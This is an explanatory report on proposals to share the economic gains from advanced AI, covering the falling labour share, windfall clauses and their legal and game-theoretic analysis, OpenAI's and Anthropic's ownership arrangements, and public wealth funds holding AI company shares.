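# Sharing the gains from advanced AI: pooled funds, taxes and why anyone pays in

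## What there is to share and who holds it by default

Most households live on wages, or on pensions and benefits that governments fund largely by taxing wages. If artificial intelligence (AI) and robots take over much of the work that people now do, less income will go to workers and more to the owners of the machines, the software and the companies behind them. Proposals to share the gains from advanced AI would pass some of that income on to everyone else. Many are written with transformative AI in mind, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work, including physical work by robots. No such AI exists yet, and economists disagree about how far it would shift incomes.

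### Wages, capital income and rent

Economists divide national income into the labour share, which workers receive in pay and benefits, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of capital. Capital covers buildings, machines, computers, software and the companies that hold them.

The US labour share was 52.7 per cent of non-farm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). It was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). AI cannot explain most of that decline, which began in 2001, according to a speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). The economist Gregory Daco thinks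 even the recent surge in productivity began before AI could have caused it (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026).

Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. If output doubles to 200 and wages rise to 70, workers have more money although their share has dropped from 60 to 35 per cent. If output doubles but wages fall to 40, workers have less money as well as a smaller share, while owners of capital receive 160. A government that depends on taxing wages would also lose revenue, with a 30 per cent tax raising 12 instead of 18.

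Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prove that wage tax revenue falls towards zero as a fraction of output as the capital share, α, approaches one. In their model workers receive 1 − α of output, so a wage tax at rate τ raises τ(1 − α) of output. Since the rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, raising it cannot prevent this decline, which would come when displaced workers may need more public support.

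Capital income has two parts. The normal return is the risk-adjusted return that investors need in order to invest, and rent here means any return above that. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and earns 30 a year after wear and tear, and its investors need 8. The normal return is 8 and the rent is 22. The investors would still build the centre if they expected the government to take all 22. If they expected it to take 25, they would be left with only 5 and would put their money elsewhere. This is why standard tax theory, as Korinek and Lockwood summarise it, favours heavy taxes on rent and none on the normal return.

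The two are harder to tell apart than the example suggests. Suppose the same investors had financed four such centres without knowing which would find customers, and three earned nothing. The fourth still earns 30, but the four average 7.5, which is less than the investors needed, so none of the 30 is rent. Korinek and Lockwood raise this difficulty about any tax on rent. It is especially serious in AI, where backers cannot know in advance which companies will win.

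### Three scenarios

How far income moves from labour to capital depends on what AI can replace. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) examines this with a deliberately simple model. Production needs physical capital, including robots and the hardware AI runs on, and instructions for operating that capital. People or AI software can supply the instructions. Output is Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where K is physical capital, H is human cognitive work and AI is the software. Capital and instructions are complements, so more of one helps little without more of the other. The scenarios differ in how H and AI combine.

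If AI remains a tool, every task still needs a person. Software's share of income rises for a time but then dwindles, because software becomes plentiful and buyers pay for human work, which stays scarce. Under partial automation, AI performs some essential tasks alone, but people must perform the rest. Workers move into those remaining tasks, which pay well because they now limit the whole economy's output. Output grows much more than in the tool scenario, and the early rise in inequality may last longer, but inequality eventually falls back towards its earlier level, as it does in the tool scenario.

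Full automation has a different outcome because production no longer needs people. A developer can copy software almost instantly onto any available hardware, so software no longer limits production. The limit becomes the supply of chips, robots and other machines, which have to be built one by one, and income goes to their owners.

| Scenario | Labour's share ends at | AI software's share ends at | Physical capital's share ends at |
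|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | a stable level, all that capital does not take | zero, after an early rise | a stable level below one |
| Partial automation | the same as for a tool | zero, after a rise that may last longer | the same as for a tool |
| Full automation | zero | zero, after a possible surge | one |

The zero for software in the last row depends on software being cheap as well as plentiful. Growiec and colleagues leave monopoly power unspecified, but a company with a lasting lead over its rivals could continue to charge high prices and keep income that the model assigns to hardware.

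Either way, the income would go to a small group, given present ownership. Inequality is usually measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. For the United States, Growiec and colleagues give 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. They take these figures from Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by an economist and a podcaster that set off much of the recent debate. Capital can become more concentrated than labour because a person has only one brain but can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to heirs. Trammell and Patel calculate that if all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South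 Africa in 2014.

### The argument for sharing and its critics

The argument for sharing the gains has three premises: labour's share of income will fall a long way, ownership of capital will stay concentrated, and markets will not spread the gains on their own. If all three hold, most people will receive a small part of a much larger total income unless someone acts to share it more widely.

Trammell and Patel begin their case for the first premise with the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Many economists replied that capital accumulation corrects itself. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers multiply, each one earns less and hands earn more. Trammell and Patel think this was true in the past but will stop being true once robots can swing the hammers and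 build more robots. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, had already set out five conditions that together drive labour's share of income to zero: people can accumulate machines but not copies of their own skills; automation is technically feasible across sectors; robots can reproduce themselves; demand does not shift towards particular goods as people get richer; and people are patient enough to keep investing.

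In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) challenges the condition on investment most strongly. Capital's share can rise from 30 to 70 per cent and then stop. For it to reach 100 per cent, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital must grow without bound, which requires that an additional machine always earn enough to repay its owner. Rapid progress makes that harder, because each new generation of chips lowers the value of the last. If hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want a 3 per cent annual return, capital can keep growing indefinitely only if every additional machine earns 33 per cent a year. Albrecht grants that robots building robots would also make capital cheaper, and he does not claim to know which effect would be larger.

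He is right that a labour share of exactly zero is a limiting case, but the argument for sharing also holds when the share is above zero. In the example above, labour still kept 20 per cent of income, and the wage tax had already lost a third of its revenue.

Demand for human work is a more serious obstacle to the first premise. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects workers to move into a "relational sector", where the person who provides a good or service is part of its value, much as farm workers once moved into factories and offices. Trammell himself shows how large this effect could be in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines consumers whose satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can give them up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human work at most 1.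 But L is fixed, and once machine-made goods are abundant, doubling them again adds almost no satisfaction. With L at 1, labour's share of spending is about 9 per cent when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10.

Trammell still doubts that this will happen. Land, patented goods and famous beaches will stay scarce too, and armies and lawyers will keep buying machine services to outdo their rivals. Attending a human performance also takes time, which people could spend on machine-made entertainment that they may come to like better. He points out that arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 per cent of US output today, and pay in that sector makes up less than 0.6 per cent. Because most work is still necessary today, these figures are weak evidence about a world in which it isn't. The answer depends on the tastes of people far richer than anyone now alive,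 and no data can settle it yet.

Before any such end point, the larger gap may open among workers. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), pay for engineers who build AI grows faster than the economy, while pay for teachers and doctors keeps pace with it. Workers who compete directly with AI, such as translators and routine programmers, earn less than before in absolute terms. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) also allows for a better outcome, in which workers on low and middle incomes gain the most.

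The second premise concerns ownership. Growiec and colleagues assume that capital stays as unequally distributed as it is now. Trammell and Patel argue that it will become more unequal, because the rich save more and can buy into companies closed to ordinary savers. Private firms held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. On the other hand, the proportion of Americans who own no shares has been falling, although it was still 42 per cent in 2022, and AI might make it cheaper to value private firms and to pool small savings. The premise would fail only if ownership spread widely before wages shrank, because people save mostly out of wages.

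Another reply is that today's rules of ownership will not last. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, finds it odd to imagine such powerful machines under 2025 property law. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains more generally that people who argue about the economics of AI often don't state their key assumptions. The point is fair, but rewriting property rules to spread the gains would itself be a sharing policy, so it is hardly evidence that a society can do without one.

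Thompson's main reply concerns the third premise. In 1810, 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture, and 200 years later 1 per cent did, yet food became far cheaper for everybody. He asks why it should matter who owns the robots if they can make everything. Competition does pass gains to customers. If rivals can build data centres like the one that earns 30, they will undercut each other until the return is close to 8, and customers will receive the 22 of rent as lower prices. A monopolist doesn't face this pressure. In Jackson and Kanik's model, it charges more and slows the spread of AI.

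Lower prices are a limited way to share the gains, however. Even if competition removed all rent, capital would still earn its normal return, and in a fully automated economy its owners would receive nearly all income. Cheap goods help people in proportion to what they can spend. Former farm workers could buy cheap food because they found other paid work. A person with neither wages nor capital would depend on free goods, which would not include land.

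The sharpest dispute is over the remedy. Trammell and Patel call a global, progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". Albrecht answers that such a tax would hurt workers for as long as they matter to production. If investors insist on a return of 8 per cent after tax, a 20 per cent tax on returns means that a project must earn 10 per cent to be funded. A project that would have earned 9 per cent goes unfunded, and the people who would have worked with its equipment earn less. International agreement would stop capital from moving abroad, but savers could still spend their money instead of investing it. Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would slow growth, but think limiting inequality justifies it. Korinek and Lockwood would rely first on taxing consumption, and turn to taxing capital mainly once AI systems absorb resources that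 never reach human consumers.

There are four main ways to move some of this income from its owners to everyone else. Under a pledge, a company commits to giving away part of its profits if they become extremely large. With a public shareholding, a publicly owned fund holds stakes in AI companies and passes the returns to citizens or to the public budget. A scheme to share computing power gives people some of the hardware's capacity, which they can use themselves or, if the rules allow, sell. A tax requires companies, owners or customers to pay the state.

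## Company pledges to give away very large profits

The best-known design for a company pledge is the windfall clause. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a contract between an AI company and a distributor, an outside body that would receive the promised share of profits and spend it for the common good. A company that signed would owe little or nothing until its yearly profit before tax passed about 1 per cent of world output, and large sums after that. O'Keefe and colleagues could find no company in history that had earned so much.

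An earlier version appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). His "common good principle" holds that people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, only for everyone's benefit. Bostrom thought companies could accept this and still reward their investors. Shareholders would receive all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and humanity would share the rest. Since hardly any company would ever reach the ceiling, the promise would cost almost nothing to make. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, the host links the clause to the same principle.

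A company that signs a windfall clause commits to giving money away before it knows how much is at stake, while an ordinary corporate donor can stop after any year. Unlike a tax, a clause is voluntary, and it can send money anywhere in the world, though governments spend most tax revenue at home. A clause pays almost nothing until profits are huge and gives the public no say in how the company uses its technology, whereas a public shareholding earns dividends at any level of profit and may carry votes. If a company gave shares to a government, as OpenAI has reportedly offered to do in the United States, that would be a public shareholding even though the gift was voluntary.

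### What a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the clause with four profit brackets. As in an income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. They set the brackets as shares of world output so that the thresholds rise as the economy grows. The dollar amounts below are based on the IMF's projection of $126.3 trillion for world output in 2026, at market exchange rates (*World Economic Outlook*, 2026).

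| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Yearly profit in dollars, 2026 | Rate owed on profit within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $500 billion would owe 1 per cent of the $374 billion above the lowest threshold. That is $3.7 billion, or 0.7 per cent of its profit. A company with a profit of $3 trillion would owe $11 billion for the 1 per cent bracket and $347 billion for the 20 per cent bracket, about $359 billion in all. That is 12 per cent of its profit, or roughly $43 for each person in the world.

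Nvidia, the chip designer, has some of the largest AI-related profits today. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its profit after tax was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter. Four quarters of profit at that rate would total $261 billion, or 0.21 per cent of world output. Under the clause, Nvidia would owe about $1.3 billion a year, or somewhat more when calculated on profit before tax.

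When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their paper, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits above the lowest threshold. The profits of Apple, the most profitable technology company, equalled 0.06 per cent of world output. Nvidia has since passed the threshold, but its profit would have to grow almost fivefold before the 20 per cent rate applied to any of it.

The 1 per cent rate deliberately raises little money, and is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. It is meant to give the company and the distributor practice while the sums are small, and to leave a record of payments that would make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound. The higher rates apply only to additional profit, so a company always keeps more by earning more.

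The brackets apply to each company's profit rather than to the total, which is a weakness for sharing the gains from AI. Ten companies that each earned 0.9 per cent of world output would together owe about $100 billion, while a single company earning the same total would owe about $2 trillion. If competition among AI companies stays strong, owners of capital could receive most of the world's income without any one company owing much.

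It also matters which companies sign. In Growiec and colleagues' full automation scenario, income goes to the owners of chips, robots and other machines, so pledges from the companies that develop AI models would miss most of it.

### Why a company might sign

Signing appeals to a company mainly because it costs little while a windfall looks unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it succeeded, it would owe $488 billion every year. But success is unlikely, and they discount future payments by 10 per cent a year, so a dollar due in 2060 counts as little more than one cent in 2019. The expected cost of the whole commitment is therefore $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year.

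This figure depends heavily on the odds of success and the date payments begin. With a 10 per cent chance of success and payments starting after ten years, the same calculation gives an expected cost of about $170 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that a company would become less willing to sign as its prospects improved, and called the project time-sensitive for that reason.

In return, a company could hope for goodwill from customers, staff and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages than companies with a poor one. They think this could matter in AI, where skilled researchers are scarce and expensive and some have protested against their employers' projects. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from companies that were already spending money on good causes, and a promise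 about a remote future may impress people less.

The political argument is more persuasive. If AI caused mass unemployment while one company earned trillions, governments might tax that company heavily or seize its assets. A company that had already promised to share its profits might avoid some of these measures, especially abroad, where people would otherwise receive nothing from its success. The company would also begin to benefit as soon as it signed, decades before it made any large payment.

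The public could lose out, however, if a pledge persuaded a government to drop a tax that would have raised more. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want the clause to replace taxes, and suggest that a well-designed and widely accepted global tax should replace the clause if one ever becomes possible. They think such a tax is not politically feasible for now, but that companies could adopt the clause without waiting for it.

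### Whether signing is lawful

Company directors must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, which raises the question of whether they can lawfully promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, the legal home of a large share of major US companies. Delaware law allows companies to donate to charity, and its courts generally defer to directors' business judgement. But the courts require gifts to be reasonable, and treat the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate donations, 10 per cent of taxable income, as a helpful guide. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the only Delaware case on the point, one side valued a donation to a museum at 7 per cent of the company's net income and the other at 15 to 17 per cent. The court approved the settlement that included the donation without deciding which valuation was right.

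Payments under the higher brackets could exceed these levels, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing. They compare it with the share options that Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005. The company had been worth $100 million earlier that year, and the options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. No company of that size could have justified paying $5.3 billion in cash, but the options were probably reasonable pay because nobody knew how valuable they would become.

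A time limit also protects the promise, since shareholders would normally have about three years from the signing to challenge it, and later payments would not restart that period. Even if a challenge succeeded, the distributor might keep its contractual rights, because it would be an innocent third party and Delaware courts are reluctant to cancel such a party's rights.

The argument is plausible for a company with a remote chance of a windfall, although no court has ruled on such a clause. It is much weaker for a company whose directors already expect enormous profits, because it depends on the promise having a low expected cost. Both the legal case and the business case therefore weaken as a windfall becomes more likely.

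### A model of when companies join

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) offers companies their own safety as a different reason to sign. It starts from a 2016 model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In this model, each company has a capability, c, the speed at which it could develop a powerful AI system without precautions. The company chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the company with the highest score wins.

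The winner's level of safety is the probability that the world avoids a disaster. A disaster leaves every company with a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a company dislikes a rival's victory. When e is 0, a company values a rival's victory as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

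Suppose the companies know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it receives (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, and the leader can raise its safety to that level without being overtaken. Above that level, the runner-up would rather cut its own precautions and win. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

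Bova and colleagues then let the companies pledge a share of the prize, τ, to good causes. They also introduce "donation enmity", written here as d, which measures how much the companies dislike seeing the money go to those causes. At 0 they value the donations as much as money of their own, and at 1 the donations are as bad as a disaster. For each unit of safety, the winner now receives 1 − τd and a loser receives (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d). Winning and losing have become more alike, which reduces the effective enmity to:

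e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

If the companies in the example above pledge half the prize and donation enmity is 0.2, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28 and safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff increases from 0.40 to 0.65, and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.47. The leader gains despite giving away half of what it wins, because it is much more likely to survive and keep the rest.

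The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company has to fear giving money away while its rivals keep theirs. Bova and colleagues first consider companies that sign before they know who is ahead. In their main example, two companies each have a capability between 0 and 2, and enmity is 0.5. Both would gain from pledging the entire prize if donation enmity was at most about 0.4. When the race is more dangerous because the companies are more numerous, closer together or more hostile, they would accept donations that they like even less.

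Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead, but their formulas point to a large exception. A leader whose advantage is at least as great as e can be fully safe without a clause, so a pledge would cost it money without making it any safer. In the two-company example, the leader is that far ahead 56 per cent of the time. Bova and colleagues base their conclusion on an average over all possible leads, which counts such a leader as willing to accept a clause. But unless it valued the donations as highly as its own money, it would accept only a clause that pledged nothing.

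This exception does little harm to safety, since the leader is already being careful. But it is a serious problem for sharing money, because a company far ahead of its rivals is the most likely to earn a windfall and would have the strongest reason to withdraw.

The favourable results depend on several assumptions. The race has one winner, so the model does not cover a market that several companies share. A single refusal cancels the clause for everyone. A disaster hurts every company equally, which is why the leader will pay so much to avoid one. Finally, the winner pays what it promised. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it might not and argue that companies would have a strong incentive to solve this problem, but their model does not include a solution.

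### How a promise could fail

A commitment is credible if whoever makes it will still have reason to keep it, or be forced to, once doing so becomes expensive. A windfall clause costs a company little at first and becomes extremely expensive just as the company becomes powerful, so it needs more protection than most contracts.

A company might try to reduce the profit that counts toward its pledge. It could move profits to a subsidiary, pay them out as dividends or sell its AI systems to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries. A company that paid dividends before meeting a binding debt to the distributor would break the law. They argue that selling the systems would not help either, because the sale price would count as profit.

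The answer about sales works only if the price reflects the coming windfall. Suppose a company sold its systems for a profit of $1 trillion before anyone knew how successful they would be. It would owe less than $9 billion, and the buyer would owe nothing even if it later earned many trillions.

Spending is another way to lower profit. A company that puts all its revenue into research and salaries has no profit to share, however valuable it becomes. O'Keefe and colleagues consider tying payments to the company's stock market value, which is harder to push down without angering shareholders. But a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

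Directors might also try to change the promise. If it is only a company policy, they can vote to drop it. A contract with a distributor is stronger because both sides must agree to any change, and US courts often enforce promises to charities even when the charity gives nothing in return. This protection depends on the distributor's independence, because a company that chooses the people who run the distributor can in effect decide for both sides.

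Even an independent distributor might struggle to enforce the contract against one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company pay the distributor's legal fees and give the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. They admit that neither measure would be enough if the rule of law broke down.

A pledge could also deter investors, who may prefer a company that has made none. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company could meet its obligation in shares and give new investors a prior claim on its profits. That would make it easier to raise money but would put the new investors ahead of the people the pledge is meant to help.

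Larks (2023) objects in a forum post, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, that the chief executive would probably decide where the money went. Suppose a chief executive owns 10 per cent of a company and the clause takes half its profits. The clause would cut his own share of the profits from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, but let him direct another 50 per cent to causes of his choice. An executive with strong political views might well prefer that, and his rivals would have more reason to stop him from winning the AI race.

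This would reverse the result of the race model, in which winners and losers feel the same way about the donations. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and half the prize pledged, safety was 0.4 without any clause. It falls to 0.31 if the winner values the donations as much as its own money but the loser's donation enmity is 0.8 because its rival picks the causes.

Readers of the post replied that a company's board could supervise the donations, and that O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed distributors outside the company's control. Larks doubted that boards would do much, since founders dominate many of them, and knew of no company that had set up a legally binding trust to give the money away. The post's own remedy is to name the recipients in advance. If everyone in the world received an equal cash payment, the winner would gain no influence from the money and the losers would have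 less to fear. The objection is therefore strong when a clause leaves the recipients open, but fixing them makes it much weaker.

Larks also points out that taxes and the clause could together take more than a company earns. Suppose a company in the top bracket earns another $100, and the government taxes profits at 60 per cent but lets companies deduct donations only up to 10 per cent of income. The company would owe $50 under the clause and $54 in tax (60 per cent of $90). Calculating the pledge from profit after tax would solve this, but a higher tax would then reduce the pledge.

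### OpenAI's cap on investor returns

In 2019 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made a promise that resembled a windfall clause. It had begun as a nonprofit and wanted to raise money from investors without giving up its charitable purpose, so it created a company in which the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. An investor who contributed $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this arrangement as a precedent. The cap was stricter than their brackets, because investors who reached it would keep none of any further profit.

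OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would abandon the cap. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Investors received ordinary shares with no limit on their returns.

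The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. That percentage falls whenever the company issues new shares that the foundation does not buy. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. It also appoints the company's directors.

Suppose, for example, that the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion. If the company eventually paid its owners $800 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but would receive $208 billion from a 26 per cent stake. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps, but would receive $1.3 trillion from the stake, plus whatever the additional shares were worth. The new arrangement leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is moderately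 successful, but the public has lost most of its protection against the extreme outcome that windfall clauses were designed for.

The cap failed as a credible commitment while OpenAI was still losing money, long before it had trillions of dollars in profit to protect. The nonprofit that was supposed to benefit from the promise also controlled the company that had made it. The main outside check was the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and who allowed the change after negotiating conditions.

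The public also cannot tell from the size of a shareholding when it will receive money, or how much. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba (2026) announced that the foundation would commit an initial $250 million to grants, partnerships and its own work on economic security in a world with advanced AI. That is about 0.2 per cent of the stake's value at the restructuring.

### The Anthropic founders' pledges

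At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the pledges come from the seven co-founders, who have each promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The company's share structure lets them do this without losing their control of most shareholder votes.

These pledges do not depend on extreme profits, so they could produce donations much sooner than a windfall clause. They are also narrower. A founder who owned 2 per cent of a company would give away 1.6 per cent of it, and the pledge would not affect other shareholders' profits.

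How firmly such a pledge binds a founder depends on its legal form. O'Keefe and colleagues describe two models. Billionaires who join the Giving Pledge promise to donate more than half their wealth, but the promise has no legal force. Entrepreneurs who join Founders Pledge legally commit to donating a percentage of the proceeds when they sell their shares. A public statement of intent is closer to the Giving Pledge, because no particular charity can sue for the money. The Anthropic founders could sign binding contracts with named charities or transfer the shares to independent ones. Until a founder does so, only conscience and reputation hold them to the pledge. Those can be powerful motives for a few well-known people, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people gave more when they had committed in advance, but the public still has no right to the money.

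### The Windfall Trust

The distributors that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched in 2020 included a "Windfall Trust", with every living person as an equal beneficiary. An organisation with the same name now exists. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes the organisation's aim as a global safety net, open to everyone, for a world in which AI causes widespread joblessness. Yelizarova, one of the organisation's founding researchers, argues in *The Missing Institution* for a global dividend system that would share AI wealth.

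The Windfall Trust's recent work has focused more on governments than on company pledges. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast episode with the trust's founder and chief executive, introduces the trust as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments for the economic effects of AI. The trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policy proposals, ranging from help with sudden job losses to responses to a permanent decline in workers' economic power. The trust also plans to help individual countries prepare for severe disruption.

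In July 2026 it held a two-day workshop in Washington with Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, 46 people from leading AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations worked through two very different scenarios for AI and the economy. They then looked for steps worth taking in 2026 under either scenario.

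## Public funds that own shares in AI companies

A windfall clause pays out only if a company becomes extraordinarily profitable and keeps its promise. Shareholders are in a stronger position because a company that pays a dividend on its founders' shares must pay the same on every other share of that class. A public wealth fund would put citizens in this position by holding shares on their behalf. Many people who propose one for AI call it a sovereign wealth fund, the usual name for a government's investment fund.

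Such a fund may own 5 per cent of a company or 50 per cent, with or without votes, whereas nationalisation means that the state takes over the whole company and runs it. A fund could also raise money years before a tax on profits would, because shares gain value as soon as investors expect profits, and the fund could then sell some at a gain.

### Four ways to fill a fund

Companies can donate shares to a public fund, or the state can take shares as a tax. The state can also buy shares with money from taxes or borrowing, or invest a stream of revenue, as Norway and Alaska have done with income from oil.

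How a fund acquires its shares determines who bears the cost. Donated shares come at the expense of the donor company's other shareholders, and a tax payable in shares spreads that cost across every company it covers. If the state buys at the market price, shareholders lose nothing and taxpayers take on the risk. Zuckerman notes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that economists have warned an American fund would add to public debt, because the federal government already runs a deficit. Investing revenue gradually also adds to the debt of a government without a surplus, and the fund takes decades to grow large.

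The main American proposals come from Sam Altman and OpenAI, from Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator, and from President Donald Trump's administration.

| Proposal | How the public would get the shares | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's American Equity Fund (2021) | Yearly tax, payable in shares | 2.5% of a large company's market value each year |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (April 2026) | Left open | No figure |
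| OpenAI's reported offer (2026) | Donation | 1% to 5% of OpenAI |
| Sanders's bill (June 2026) | Tax, payable in shares | 50% of each company covered |
| Intel stake (August 2025) | Purchase, mostly with grants already promised to Intel | 9.9% of Intel |
| Nvidia idea (late 2026) | Not announced | Not announced |

### OpenAI's proposals

According to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Altman's plan would have taxed companies above a certain valuation at 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, payable in shares. Payment in shares avoids two common problems with wealth taxes. A company with no spare cash can still pay by issuing new shares. Once a company is clearly above the threshold, nobody needs to agree on its exact value, because 2.5 per cent of its shares is always worth 2.5 per cent of its market value.

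The public's holding would build up slowly. If nobody sold the shares, it would reach 22 per cent of a company after ten years and half after about 27. But the charge would apply every year, to new investments as well as old ones, so an investor who needs an 8 per cent return would have to find a project that earned 10.8 per cent.

OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 with a policy paper that proposed a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The paper leaves governments and AI companies to work out together where the fund's first assets would come from. Tech Policy Press criticised its mechanisms as vague, which is fair on this point because the source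 of the assets determines who pays.

Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, later reported that Altman and White House officials had discussed a government stake for more than a year, and that OpenAI would donate between 1 and 5 per cent of its equity. The two sides had not agreed final terms. A person familiar with the talks told Semafor that Altman had in mind a cross between Alaska's fund and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children.

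Tom's Hardware calculated that a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion. Shared among about 342 million Americans, the stake would be worth about $125 each. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, each person would receive about $6 a year.

OpenAI wants other AI developers to give similar stakes, and any such deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked more like a "political move" than a way to benefit the public. The small sums support that view, although a stake could be worth much more if OpenAI grew.

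### Stakes the US government already holds

The Trump administration has acquired shares in an unprecedented 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The best known is the chipmaker Intel. The government received 9.9 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion in August 2025, according to The Preamble's *What Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders Agree On*. Most of the money came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories.

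For Intel's shareholders, the deal worked much like a tax payable in shares. The government bought its stake with money it had already committed to Intel as grants, which should have cost shareholders nothing. The existing shareholders therefore paid for the stake through dilution, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump, activist investor in the White House* points out. Intel's board also believed it had little choice. Board papers describe a Commerce Department lawyer warning the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*.

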